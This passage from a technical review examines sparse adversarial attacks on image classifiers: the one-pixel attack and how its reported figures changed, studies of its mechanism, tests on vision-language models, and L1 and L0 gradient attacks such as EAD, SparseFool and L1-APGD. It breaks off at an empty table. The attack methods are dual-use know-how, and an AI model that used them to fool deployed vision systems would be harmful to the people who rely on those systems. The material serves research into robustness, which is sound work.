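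The second experiment also shows that running nine targeted attacks per image gains little over running one untargeted attack. At least one of the nine succeeded for 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% of the 300 images, and the untargeted attack did about as well on its 500 images. An attacker who would accept any error can therefore probably avoid most of the queries by running only the untargeted attack.

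The networks were less confident in their errors on the original images, where targeted attacks gave the wrong class an average probability of between 51% and 55%. On the Kaggle images, the average for successful attacks was 79.40%, 75.02% and 67.67% on the three networks. Su and colleagues take the lower confidence as another sign of robustness, but the stopping rule explains at least part of the difference. The Kaggle attack continued until the target class reached 90% or the generations ran out. The attack on the original images stopped as soon as the target class overtook the original class, which can happen at 50% or less.

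### ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment tested AlexNet, an early deep network that classified 57.3% of images correctly without an attack. Changing one pixel succeeded on 16.04% of the images, which were 227 by 227 pixels. The final version of the paper reports 105 images and an earlier version 150, but neither number gives exactly that percentage (17 successes out of 106 would). The result rests on about 17 to 24 successful attacks. Su and colleagues say they followed the same procedure as on CIFAR-10. If so, AlexNet's own predictions again served as the true labels, which matters more here because AlexNet misclassifies about 43% of images.

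Su and colleagues also kept the same population and number of generations as for CIFAR-10, although an image of this size has 51,529 pixels, about 50 times as many. Forty thousand queries are too few to try every pixel even once, so a longer search might well have succeeded more often.

Successful attacks gave the wrong class an average probability of 22.91%. A uniform distribution over 1,000 classes would give each one only 0.1%, although Su and colleagues describe the probabilities as nearly uniform. They note that the fitness function rewarded only lowering the true class's probability, not raising that of any particular wrong class, so other fitness functions should give different confidence levels.

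### Three and five pixels

The same method can change several pixels at once if each candidate holds five numbers per pixel. Su and colleagues tried this on Kaggle images. With three pixels on AllConv, untargeted success rose from 68.71% to 86.53% and targeted success from 19.82% to 40.57%. With five pixels on Network in Network, untargeted success rose from 71.66% to 86.34% and targeted success from 23.15% to 44.00%.

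Extra pixels therefore helped most when the attack aimed for a chosen class. With five pixels, the attack could make the network classify a considerable number of images as any of eight other classes. The figures do not show how much the fourth and fifth pixels added, because the two experiments used different networks. Adding pixels also makes the search harder, since a five-pixel candidate has 25 numbers instead of five.

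### Random search and the number of queries

To check whether evolution helped, Su and colleagues compared the attack with random search, which repeatedly gives a random pixel a random colour. Random search succeeded on 49.70% of the Kaggle images for AllConv, 41.72% for Network in Network and 15.57% for VGG16. The evolutionary attack's success rates were higher by 19, 30 and 48 percentage points, respectively.

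It is unclear how fair this comparison was. Su and colleagues write that random search made 100 attempts per image, but also that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. Neither number matches the attack's settings of 400 candidates over 100 generations, which make 40,000 evaluations. The total would be 80,000 if the program evaluated the parents again in every generation. The attack's success rates also combine nine targeted runs per image, so the attack may have had several times as many queries as random search even if each run had the same limit as random search.

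If random search had 80,000 attempts per image, it tried each pixel in about 78 colours on average, and the large gap on VGG16 is good evidence that evolution helps. If it had only 100, it tested fewer than a tenth of the pixels and still succeeded on almost half of the images for AllConv. In that case, much of evolution's lead might come from its extra queries. With either budget, the results for AllConv and Network in Network support the paper's claim that vulnerable pixels were common in those images.

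Finding an adversarial image took an average of 16,000 queries on AllConv, 12,400 on Network in Network, 20,000 on VGG16 and 25,600 on AlexNet. These averages equal 31 to 64 generations. Testing all nine target classes on one image could take up to 360,000 queries.

A simpler search on CIFAR-10 would try every pixel in each of the eight extreme colours. This would take 8,192 queries, fewer than any of these averages. It would miss errors that need an intermediate colour, but it would give the same answer every time. More recent comparisons of black-box attacks often use the random-search method Sparse-RS instead of differential evolution.

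Torchattacks, a software library of ready-made attacks, includes a version of the one-pixel attack that defaults to 10 candidates and 10 steps. That makes about 100 queries, a four-hundredth of the original limit, so a model that withstands the default version may still be vulnerable to the full attack.

Successful attacks on the three CIFAR-10 networks changed each colour channel of the pixel by an average of 123 to 145 out of 255. The attack places no limit on this change, so the pixel can stand out. A companion paper, *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution*, presents an attack that changes more pixels but controls the distortion through its fitness function.

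### Which classes turn into which

The attack succeeded mostly between certain pairs of classes. On the Kaggle images, changing one pixel could often make the classifier label a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as a car. Cats and dogs were also a vulnerable pair on the original test set. For most pairs, the attack succeeded about equally often in both directions.

One exception was Network in Network, where it was fairly easy to turn Kaggle's ships into other classes but hard to turn other images into ships. On the original test set, ships often became aeroplanes, while the reverse was much rarer. JSMA had shown a similar imbalance with the digits 1 and 7 on MNIST. Su and colleagues suggest that a class like ship may occupy a long, thin region of the input space, with most of its images close to the edge. The exceptions differed between networks, so they seem to depend on the network as well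 as on what the objects look like.

Vulnerable images often lay close to several classes. The rates above imply that when the targeted attack could change an image's class at all, it could move the image to an average of 1.3 to 1.7 wrong classes on the original test set and 2.3 to 2.9 on the Kaggle images. In one extreme case, different one-pixel changes made AllConv classify a photograph of a dog as each of the nine other classes, with a probability close to 100% each time.

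## How the one-pixel result was received and re-examined

The one-pixel paper became known for the share of images that a network misclassified after one pixel changed. Su and colleagues posted the first version in October 2017 and revised this figure several times over the next two years.

| Version | Images misclassified | Average confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint, October 2017 | 73.8% | 98.7% |
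| Second preprint, November 2017 | 70.97% | 97.47% |
| Third preprint, February 2018 | 68.36% | 73.22% |
| Journal version, 2019 | 67.97% | 74.03% |

The success rate fell by only six points, while the average confidence fell by about 25. The most important correction, which is not in the table, concerned which images the team had attacked. In the third preprint, Su and colleagues wrote that the images came from the CIFAR-10 test dataset. In a later preprint, they reported exactly the same rates for the three networks but wrote that the images came from Kaggle's altered version of the test set.

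The later preprint also added the experiment on the original test images, where untargeted attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time on average, less than half the headline figure. This rate may be somewhat low, because the team cut the search to 300 candidates and 50 generations to save time, at least for the targeted attacks. They justify the cut by saying that attacks on the Kaggle images always succeeded early. But the average query counts they report for those attacks work out to 31 to 50 generations, so the reduced limit may have stopped some searches too soon.

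The ImageNet figure changed much more. The third preprint reported that the one-pixel attack succeeded on 41.22% of 600 validation images, with an average confidence of 5.52% in the wrong class. The later preprint reports success on 16.04% of 150 test images, with a confidence of 22.91%. It does not explain the drop, although it notes that how images are resized or cropped can affect the success rate. It still mentions a confidence of 5.53%, which is probably why it describes AlexNet's probabilities as nearly uniform.

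### Press and surveys

News coverage began with the first version. BBC's *AI image recognition fooled by single pixel change* reported that changing one pixel had fooled the networks on about 74% of the test images. It was out by 3 November 2017, when Decoherency's blog post *A school bus is not an ostrich* quoted it. The BBC did not name the test set or mention that each picture had only 1,024 pixels. Su told the BBC that the team knew of no dataset or network that was much more robust than the others. The team's later results contradict this, since success rates differed widely between the three test sets.

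Gizmodo repeated the 74% figure and mentioned the image size, but wrongly credited the Kyushu team with making a classifier label a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle by changing one pixel. Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT made the turtle, and their method was not a single-pixel attack.

Hackaday's *One Pixel Attack Fools Neural Networks* (2018) was more sceptical. It pointed out that every pixel matters in a 32-by-32-pixel image, and argued that the networks were poor, classifying only about 68% of images correctly. That number seems to be the attack's success rate, since the networks' accuracy was 85% to 88%. But Hackaday was probably right that many of the images' labels were easy to change because the networks' confidence in them was low from the start.

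Surveys repeated the early figures. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives the second preprint's figures of 70.97% and 97.47%, but describes the images only as "the tested images". *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists the Kaggle, original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rates separately, so readers can see how much they differ.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) still makes the stronger claim that changing one pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification". But on the original CIFAR-10 images, the untargeted attack failed about 70% of the time. When it succeeded, the average confidence was only 54 to 60%, depending on the network.

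### How one pixel's effect spreads

Two members of the Kyushu group then asked how such a small change can reach the output at all. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, compared what happens inside a network when it processes the original image and the altered one. Each layer of a convolutional network applies a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. For layer i, the propagation map is

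PMᵢ = max over k of |FMᵢ,ₖ − FMᵢ,ₖ^adv|,

where FMᵢ,ₖ is the feature map of filter k for the original image and FMᵢ,ₖ^adv the one for the altered image. The result is a picture of where in the layer the changed pixel had an effect. A second version averages over the filters instead of taking the maximum. The preprint's formulas lack the absolute value, which would hide places where the altered image produces larger numbers. Vargas and Su added it in the version published in 2020.

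They applied the method to a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. In one successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and grew from layer to layer until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last feature map. The averaged map was much fainter, so the large differences were concentrated in a few filters.

Vargas and Su found it surprising that the effect of one pixel could cover the whole map. The spread follows from the network's design. A 3 by 3 filter passes a pixel's influence to 9 positions, a second such layer extends it to 25, and a third to 49. After n layers, the influence can cover a square 2n + 1 positions wide, and layers that shrink the image speed this up. However, the design does not guarantee that the effect stays strong as it spreads.

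A strong effect on the last layer was not enough to change the prediction. Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel to places where the attack failed. In one case, the pixel's influence had almost vanished by the last layer. In another, its influence was at least as strong as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence in the correct class fell from 99% to 52%. In a third, the influence was also strong, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

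A larger comparison of 1,000 attacks on the ResNet gave the same result. The average size of the difference in each layer was very similar for the 318 attacks that succeeded and the 682 that failed. The main distinction was that the successful pixels were closer to the centre of the image.

The maps cannot separate the two groups partly because they record how much each feature changed but not which class the change favours. Suppose a feature in the last layer counts towards "cat". Raising it by 2 and lowering it by 2 produce the same propagation map, but only lowering it brings a photograph of a cat closer to being misclassified. The maps therefore show how one pixel can influence the whole network, but not why a particular pixel changes the predicted class.

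Vargas and Su also suggest that the altered pixel draws the network's attention away from the object, but they did not test this idea.

### Neighbouring pixels

Vargas and Su's second experiment tested how much the pixel's position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on the ResNet and on LeNet, counting a success only if the network had classified the image correctly before the attack. For each success, they applied the same change to a random pixel elsewhere in the original image, and then to one of the eight pixels next to the successful one.

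| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The first row is a share of the 5,000 images, and the other two are shares of the successful attacks. A neighbouring pixel was about seven times as likely to work as a random one on LeNet, and ten times as likely on the ResNet.

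Vargas and Su conclude that the weak point is a receptive field, the patch of the image that a unit in the network responds to, and that neighbouring pixels are equally vulnerable. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Neighbours did better than random pixels, which would not happen if vulnerability belonged to isolated pixels. But the same change failed at about two thirds of the neighbours, as expected, because a filter gives each position in its patch a different weight. The experiment did not search for new colours, so a different colour might have worked at some of those neighbours.

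They also take the similar rates for neighbouring pixels, 33.1% and 31.3%, as evidence that different networks share this property, but two networks are too few to rule out coincidence.

### How many images fail

The locality experiment also provides new success rates. The attack succeeded on 33% of images against the ResNet, in line with what Su and colleagues found on the original test set. Against LeNet it succeeded on 59%, the only rate above half outside the experiment on Kaggle's images. It is slightly uncertain whether the LeNet result really falls outside that set, because Vargas and Su call their images simply CIFAR-10, the name under which the Kaggle results first appeared.

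Other teams' one-pixel attacks also succeeded on some images, but on fewer of them. The two gradient attacks that Dong and colleagues compared succeeded on only 12 to 15% of CIFAR-10 images with one pixel. All these searches were incomplete, so the true rates could be higher. There is therefore strong evidence that changing one pixel can make ordinary networks misclassify a sizeable minority of CIFAR-10 images. Only the results for LeNet and for the altered Kaggle pictures support the claim that it can do so for most images. On ImageNet, the only network tested was AlexNet, which dates from 2012.

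In follow-up work by the same group, Su (2019) tried several variants of differential evolution with five pixels and fooled the same three types of network, which suggests that the weakness does not depend on one form of the search. But we can infer little from five-pixel attacks about how often one pixel is enough.

### Checking every pixel

On small greyscale images, every possible one-pixel change can be tested without a guided search. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has only about 200,000 one-pixel variants, which a machine testing a million images a second would finish in a fifth of a second. The same machine would need almost five hours for one CIFAR-10 photograph. A complete check is also more conclusive than a guided search, because if it finds no error, none exists.

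*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepCheck, a tool that checked every pixel in a set of digit images. Symbolic execution treats an input as an unknown and works out whether any value for it would change a program's result. DeepCheck mapped all the attackable pixels in each image, whereas differential evolution normally stops at the first successful attack.

For two-pixel attacks, DeepCheck searched only among the 5% of pixels it ranked most important. In a 28 by 28 image, that is about 39 pixels, which form 741 of the more than 300,000 possible pairs. Many of the successful pairs included a pixel that could fool the classifier by itself, but several did not, so a search for single pixels would have missed them.

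Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) note in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* that Nam and colleagues also used exhaustive search for one-pixel attacks. Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of queries. Morshed and colleagues describe a move towards attacks that use saliency to choose pixels, and towards program synthesis, in which software writes the search procedure.

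### Medical images, traffic signs and faces

Researchers have also tried the attack on other kinds of images. Morshed and colleagues cite studies in which one pixel changed a medical diagnosis or the reading of a traffic sign, and others in which very small changes fooled face recognition systems. These examples show that such errors are possible, but a hospital or carmaker would also need to know how often they happen and whether the altered pixel survives the camera, compression and resizing that come before the classifier.

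Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies published between October 2017 and February 2026. They could not obtain 25 of the 73 papers that looked relevant. They criticise the field for relying on toy benchmarks, testing on too few datasets and measuring success inconsistently. Differential evolution is still the dominant method.

### Transformers and vision-language models

There are few one-pixel tests of modern architectures. Morshed and colleagues list the vulnerability of transformers as a subject for future research. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes each patch as a unit. In the version of CLIP with 32-by-32-pixel patches, one pixel is 1/1,024 of a patch, the same share as in a whole CIFAR-10 image. Unlike a convolutional network, a transformer can pass information between distant parts of the image in its first layer. These facts alone don't show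 how often changing one pixel would fool a transformer.

The nearest evidence comes from Botocan and colleagues, who changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels of ImageNet photographs. They attacked four vision-language models (ALIGN, AltCLIP, CLIP and GroupViT), which classify an image by matching it to written descriptions, and two ordinary classifiers, ResNet-50 and VAN, for comparison. They used a modified form of differential evolution that starts each child from the best candidate found so far, uses crossover, and keeps the best half of all parents and children. This preserves less variety among the candidates than the original attack did.

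The vision-language models were easier to fool than the two classifiers. On ALIGN, an untargeted attack that changed a block of 16 pixels (less than 0.02% of the image) succeeded 99% of the time. On the other five models, scattered pixels worked better than blocks or lines.

Botocan and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two groups comes from how the models were trained. Accuracy may also contribute. Without an attack, ResNet-50 and VAN classified about 80% of the images correctly, compared with 32 to 70% for the vision-language models, and a less accurate model probably has more images close to a decision boundary.

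They also report that models with a convolutional image encoder are more vulnerable than those with a transformer. However, ALIGN was the only convolutional model among the four vision-language models, and ResNet-50, which is also convolutional, held up better than the vision-language models. The attack also changed pixels after the image had been resized for the model, which gave the attacker an advantage over one who can only supply a photograph. Resizing a large photograph can blend a single altered pixel with its neighbours or remove it.

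## Attacks that replace the pixel count with the L1 norm

Greedy attacks pick pixels one at a time and often pick badly. Other attacks limit or minimise the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the changes, instead of the number of changed pixels. The L1 norm is much easier to work with because it grows steadily as an entry moves away from its original value, so an attack can trade it off against the margin, and because the set of perturbations within an L1 budget is convex. The aim is for a perturbation with a small L1 norm to change few entries as well.

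### Why a small total tends to be sparse

For a linear classifier on an image with only two entries, the changes (a, b) that bring the margin to exactly zero form a straight line. Changes with a given L2 norm form a circle around the original image, and those with a given L1 norm form a diamond with its corners on the two axes. The smallest successful change in either norm is where the growing shape first touches the line. The circle usually touches it where both a and b are nonzero, while the diamond usually touches it at a corner, where only one entry has changed. The exception for the diamond is a line parallel to one of its sides, which happens when the two entries have weights of equal magnitude.

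Suppose the weights are 0.3 and 0.2 and the margin is 0.4. Changing the first entry by one unit reduces the margin by 0.3, while the same change to the second reduces it by 0.2. The solution with the smallest L1 norm therefore changes the first entry by 1.33 and leaves the second alone. Modas notes that under some conditions the L1 solution to a problem with linear constraints is also the sparsest one.

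But pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a limit known as the box, so no entry can change by 1.33. If the first entry starts at 0, it can rise to 1 and remove 0.3 of the margin, and the second must rise by 0.5 to remove the rest. The attack has to change another entry each time one reaches its limit.

The box can also make the L1 solution differ from the sparsest one. Suppose the attack has to remove 0.15 of the margin, and two entries with weights 0.3 and 0.2 start at 0.9 and 0. The L1 attack raises the first entry by 0.1, where it reaches the upper limit of 1, and the second by 0.6, for a total change of 0.7. Raising only the second entry, by 0.75, removes the same margin with one changed entry instead of two. The L1 attack ranks entries by weight, while the sparsest attack ranks them by weight times the largest change available.

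### EAD: a penalty that sets small changes to zero

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The name stands for elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks, an elastic net being a penalty that combines the L1 and L2 norms. For an original image x₀ and a target class t, the attack solves

minimise c · f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂², with every entry of x between 0 and 1.

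The term f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, with a floor at −κ. If κ is above zero, the attack continues until the target class leads by κ. The attack searches for a suitable c in nine rounds of up to 1,000 steps each. With β = 0, the problem reduces to Carlini and Wagner's.

Each step has two parts. The attack first takes an ordinary gradient step on everything except the L1 penalty, which gives a provisional image z. It then shrinks the change in every entry:

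- if zᵢ is within β of the original value, entry i returns to exactly that value;
- if zᵢ is further away, it moves back towards the original by β, and the attack then clips it to the range from 0 to 1.

With β = 0.01 and an original value of 0.50, a provisional value of 0.508 goes back to 0.50, while 0.53 becomes 0.52. Entries that matter little to the classifier therefore return to their original values at every step.

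The L1 penalty had little effect without this shrinking step. Carlini and Wagner had kept each pixel value in the allowed range by writing it as a smooth function that cannot leave that range, and Chen and colleagues also added the L1 penalty to that version. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered its average L1 norm only from 22.46 to 22.27. With the shrinking step, the same increase lowered the norm from 22.63 to 13.56.

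The printed formula shrinks by β, whereas the standard method shrinks by β times the step size. Since the step size starts at 0.01 and then decreases, the effective penalty is at least 100 times as heavy as the one in the objective. Reimplementing the attack with the standard formula and the same β should therefore produce less sparse results.

On CIFAR-10, the attack reached randomly chosen target classes with an average L1 norm of 6.07, compared with 13.62 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Its L2 norm was higher (0.61 versus 0.39), as was its largest single change (0.17 versus 0.044). On ImageNet, its L1 norm was 41, compared with 232 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both attacks succeeded every time.

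Chen and colleagues did not report how many entries changed, but their average L1 and L2 norms allow a rough estimate. Any perturbation must change at least (‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂)² entries, or about 98 of the 3,072 entries on CIFAR-10 for EAD and 1,200 for the L2 attack. The L1 penalty makes the perturbation sparser, but Taylor JSMA changed an average of only 37.5 entries in targeted attacks on another CIFAR-10 network. EAD may change more entries partly because its objective includes a squared L2 term, which penalises one large change more than several small ones with the same total.

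### SparseFool: one entry at a time towards a plane

*SparseFool* builds on DeepFool, an earlier L2 attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and moves to the nearest point where the prediction would change. Replacing the L2 norm with the L1 norm in DeepFool gives many pixels values outside the valid range. On VGG-16, an ImageNet network, this version fooled the classifier on almost 100% of images by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19, but clipping the new values to the valid range cut the success rate to 13%. Clipping during the search did not help.

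SparseFool therefore includes the box in the search:

1. Run ordinary L2 DeepFool from the current image to find a nearby point x_B on the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes.
2. Compute the gradient w of the difference between the new class's logit and the original class's logit at x_B. Treat the boundary as the flat plane through x_B at right angles to w.
3. Take the entry with the largest |wᵢ| that this round has not used yet. Move it by the amount that would reach the plane without any other change, and clip it to the valid range.
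4. If the image has not reached the plane, that entry is at its limit, so repeat step 3 with the next one.
5. Once the image reaches the plane, check the real classifier. If the prediction has not changed, start again from step 1 with the altered image.

The method relies on the decision boundary being nearly flat around the image, as earlier studies of deep networks had found, but the boundary is only flat locally. A sparse perturbation usually has a larger L2 norm than the dense one used to locate the plane, so it can move the image to where the boundary has curved away from that plane. The attack then needs more rounds, and it never restores entries that it changed in earlier rounds but no longer needs.

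The parameter λ controls how far beyond the plane the attack aims. Raising it from 1 makes the attack succeed in fewer rounds and fail less often, but changes more pixels. The experiments used λ = 1 on MNIST and λ = 3 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the median share of pixels changed, the equivalent number of pixels and the average time per image.

| | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack with more pixels |
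|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.66% (13 pixels), 0.14 s | 4.85% (38), 0.66 s | 9.43% (74), 310 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 1.07% (11 pixels), 0.34 s | 2.25% (23), 6.3 s | 0.15% (1.5), 103 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.27% (13 pixels), 0.69 s | 3.91% (40), 8.7 s | 0.20% (2), 167 s |

The last column comes from only 100 images per network. For each image, the one-pixel attack started with one pixel and added more until it succeeded. JSMA aimed at a random class rather than the easiest one, but stopped at any misclassification.

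SparseFool's main advantage was speed. It fooled four ImageNet networks on every image, taking 5 to 10 seconds per image and changing a median of 0.14 to 0.29% of the pixels. Setting a similar number of random entries to extreme values succeeded on only 10 to 18% of images, so the choice of entries mattered. On VGG-16, the median was 0.18%, or about 90 pixels. Respecting the pixel range thus required roughly five times as many pixels as the invalid version of DeepFool, although this compares a median with an average.

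SparseFool gained speed by giving up some sparsity. On CIFAR-10, it changed 11 to 13 pixels where differential evolution found solutions with one or two. Its perturbations would therefore have exceeded a fixed limit of ten pixels on at least half of the images, even though its reported success rate was 100%. A lower λ might have narrowed the gap. GreedyFool was also sparser on ImageNet, with a median of 27 pixels, while SparseFool's 0.14% on Inception-v3 would be about 125 pixels at the same image size.

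### L1-APGD: projecting onto the ball and the box together

EAD and SparseFool both look for a small perturbation. Projected gradient descent instead alternates gradient steps with projections back into a fixed L1 budget ε. Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that earlier L1 versions handled both the steps and the projections poorly because they did not fully account for the pixel range.

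Without the box constraint, which keeps each entry between 0 and 1, the best step under a linear approximation would use the whole L1 budget on the entry with the steepest slope. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 12, but the constraint limits the change in any one entry to at most 1. The best step is then found by sorting the entries by slope and moving each to its limit, steepest first, until the budget runs out. An entry with a random starting value can move by 0.5 on average, so the step should change about 2ε entries. For ε = 12, an exact calculation gives an expected number of about 25.

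SLIDE, an L1 attack that Tramèr and Boneh introduced in 2019, also changes several entries per step, but the share it changes is fixed. By default, it moves the 1% of entries with the steepest slopes (31 entries on CIFAR-10) by the same amount. Croce and Hein found that 1% worked best on average but that the best share differed between classifiers.

The second part is the projection. Earlier attacks first projected onto the L1 ball, the set of all perturbations within the budget, and then clipped the pixel values to the box. The result always satisfies both constraints, but it can leave much of the budget unused. Suppose the budget is 1, and a step would raise one entry by 1.3 and another by 0.9. The first entry starts at 0.8 and can rise by only 0.2, while the second starts at 0.1 and can rise by 0.9.

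| | First entry | Second entry | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| After projecting onto the ball | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| After clipping to the box | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Exact projection onto both | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Projecting onto the ball subtracts the same amount, 0.6, from both changes. This reserves 0.7 of the budget for the first entry, which can use only 0.2, and the later clipping cannot give the remainder to the second. The exact projection takes the limits into account when it chooses how much to subtract, and here it subtracts only 0.1 before clipping. In general, the change in entry i becomes

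max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ)),

where uᵢ is the proposed value, xᵢ the original value and γᵢ the room left in that direction. This λ is not SparseFool's setting but the smallest nonnegative number that brings the total within the budget. Finding it takes about as long as projecting onto the ball alone.

Croce and Hein proved that the two-stage method never uses more of the budget than the exact projection, and that it uses strictly less under fairly weak conditions. In simulations, the shortfall was largest when a step changed fewer than 50 entries, as SLIDE's steps do. The two-stage method therefore keeps such an attack away from perturbations that use the full budget, which are often the most harmful.

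Their attack, L1-APGD, combines the exact projection with steps that become sparser over time. The first steps change a fifth of all entries. At regular intervals, the attack sets the number of entries per step to two thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far. It starts with three times the allowed budget, then uses twice the budget, and keeps within the allowed budget only for the last 40% of its steps. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 12, for three models trained to resist different kinds of perturbation.

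| Model trained against | Accuracy without an attack | EAD | SLIDE | L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 perturbations | 87.1% | 64.6% | 66.6% | 61.3% |
| L2 perturbations | 89.1% | 37.7% | 32.3% | 27.1% |
| L-infinity perturbations | 88.7% | 14.5% | 14.2% | 8.0% |

L1-APGD and SLIDE each ran for 100 steps, and EAD ran for 900. L1-APGD was the strongest attack on 11 of the 12 models in the full comparison. The exception was a model with severe gradient masking, which still classified 41.4% of images correctly under L1-APGD, 33.3% under SLIDE and 20.2% under a black-box random search. The model in the first row was trained on perturbations generated by L1-APGD.

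### Why an L1 budget does not guarantee sparsity

These results measure how well the attacks use an L1 budget, not how many pixels they change. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white or to change all 3,072 entries by 0.0039 each, which is almost exactly one of the 255 brightness steps. Both changes have the same L1 norm, although only the first is sparse.

Minimising the L1 norm does not always minimise the number of changed features either. In the earlier linear example with ten strong features, moving three of them fully and a fourth by a third gives an L1 norm of 3.33, and so does moving all ten by a third. The norm also counts each colour channel separately, so an attacker minimising it has no reason to finish recolouring one pixel before starting on another.

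### How much L1 attacks depend on large changes

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) measured how well L1 attacks work when they cannot change any single entry by much. The study kept the L1 budget fixed and tested six caps on the change per entry, from 64/255 down to 2/255. It used three attacks: L1-APGD, SLIDE and the L1 version of FMN, a minimum-norm attack. Each attack was run on six ordinary classifiers, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, giving 18 attack-classifier pairs. The main L1 budgets were 4 on the two CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet.

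For each combination, Shirian and colleagues found the lowest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. This cap was 32/255 or lower in all 18 combinations, with a median of 8/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate, while the largest change to any entry fell by a median of 80%.

They measured how widely a perturbation was spread by its effective support, (‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂)², which also gave the estimate for EAD. It equals the number of changed entries if all the changes are the same size, and is lower otherwise. The median increase was 177%, so the perturbations covered nearly three times as many entries.

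A capped attack might look more spread out only because it used less of its budget. To rule this out, the team reran the uncapped attack on each image with its budget set to the total the successful capped attack had used. The table shows the medians for L1-APGD.

| | Largest change, uncapped | Largest change, capped | Effective support, uncapped | Effective support, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
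| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.306 | 0.063 | 37 entries | 90 entries |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.457 | 0.016 | 215 entries | 1,770 entries |

The uncapped attack concentrates its changes, but both kinds of perturbation succeed with the same total change. An L1 attack's success on an ordinary classifier is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. Even the uncapped perturbations were not extremely sparse, since 37 entries on CIFAR-10 cover at least 13 pixels.

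The attack has to apply the cap while it searches. On CIFAR-10, L1-APGD succeeded on 92% of images when it searched under a cap of 16/255, but only 47% when the team clipped its finished perturbations to the same cap. For FMN, the figures were 92% and 4%. L1-DeepFool had failed in the same way, because clipping removes part of the perturbation without moving it elsewhere.

The 97% figure depends on how strong the uncapped attacks were, and some of them clearly missed successful perturbations. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, although every capped perturbation was also allowed without the cap. The selected cap of 4/255 gave 67.3%, which is 106% of the uncapped success rate but only 85% of the best result. SLIDE's uncapped runs also used its original projection while its capped runs used the exact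 one, which may have made the cap seem less harmful to the attack's success. Stronger versions of L1-APGD and FMN still kept about 96% of their success on CIFAR-10 when capped, so weak uncapped attacks do not explain the whole result.

Requiring 99% instead of 95% raised the median cap from 8/255 to 32/255. Doubling the L1 budget lowered the cap in 10 of the 18 combinations and left it unchanged in the other 8, perhaps because a larger total lets the attack spread its changes more widely.

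Results were mixed on classifiers trained to resist attacks. On one trained against L1 perturbations, L1-APGD kept 97% of its success at a cap of 32/255, but its success rate was already low, falling from 8.7% of images to 8.4%. On two transformers trained against L-infinity perturbations, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, L1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success even at the loosest cap, 64/255. These models were trained to withstand small changes to every entry, so spreading the budget widely probably makes an attack much less effective against them. However, SLIDE kept its full success on the ImageNet transformer at a cap of 4/255, so the need for large changes depends on the attack as well as the model.

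## Gradient attacks that limit or minimise the pixel count directly

An attack can satisfy an L1 limit while making thousands of tiny changes, so other gradient attacks directly control the number of changed pixels. A gradient shows how to recolour a pixel, but not whether it should be among the few that change. Each attack therefore needs its own rule for adding pixels to the set of changed pixels and removing them from it.

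### Removing pixels from a dense attack

The L0 attack by Carlini and Wagner starts with every pixel available and rules pixels out one at a time. It relies on their targeted L2 attack, which solves the same problem as EAD without the L1 penalty. As in EAD, f is the amount by which the target class's logit falls short of the highest other logit, and the constant c sets its weight against the size of the change. The L0 attack repeats four steps:

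1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still available.
2. At the adversarial image, compute the slope gᵢ of f for each pixel and multiply it by the pixel's change δᵢ. The product estimates how much that pixel helped to lower f.
3. Freeze the pixel that helped least at its original value.
4. Start again with the remaining pixels, and stop when the L2 attack fails.

The printed formula picks the pixel with the smallest gᵢδᵢ to freeze. A useful pixel lowers f, so its product is negative, and the formula taken literally would freeze the most useful pixel first. The accompanying explanation makes clear that the least useful pixel should be frozen first, and Zhong and Liu describe the rule as using the absolute value of the product.

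Ranking pixels only by the size of their change is simpler, but it led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels. At a minimum of the L2 objective, the change in any pixel that still has room to move is proportional to its slope, so both rankings order those pixels the same way. The rankings differ for pixels that have reached black or white. Such a pixel may have changed only slightly because it had little room, even though the attack depends on it.

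The attack begins with c = 0.0001 and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds. Each round starts from the previous solution, which usually needs only a small adjustment after one more pixel is frozen. The attack succeeded every time, and the table shows the average number of pixels changed.

| | Easiest target class | Average target class | Hardest target class |
|---|---|---|---|
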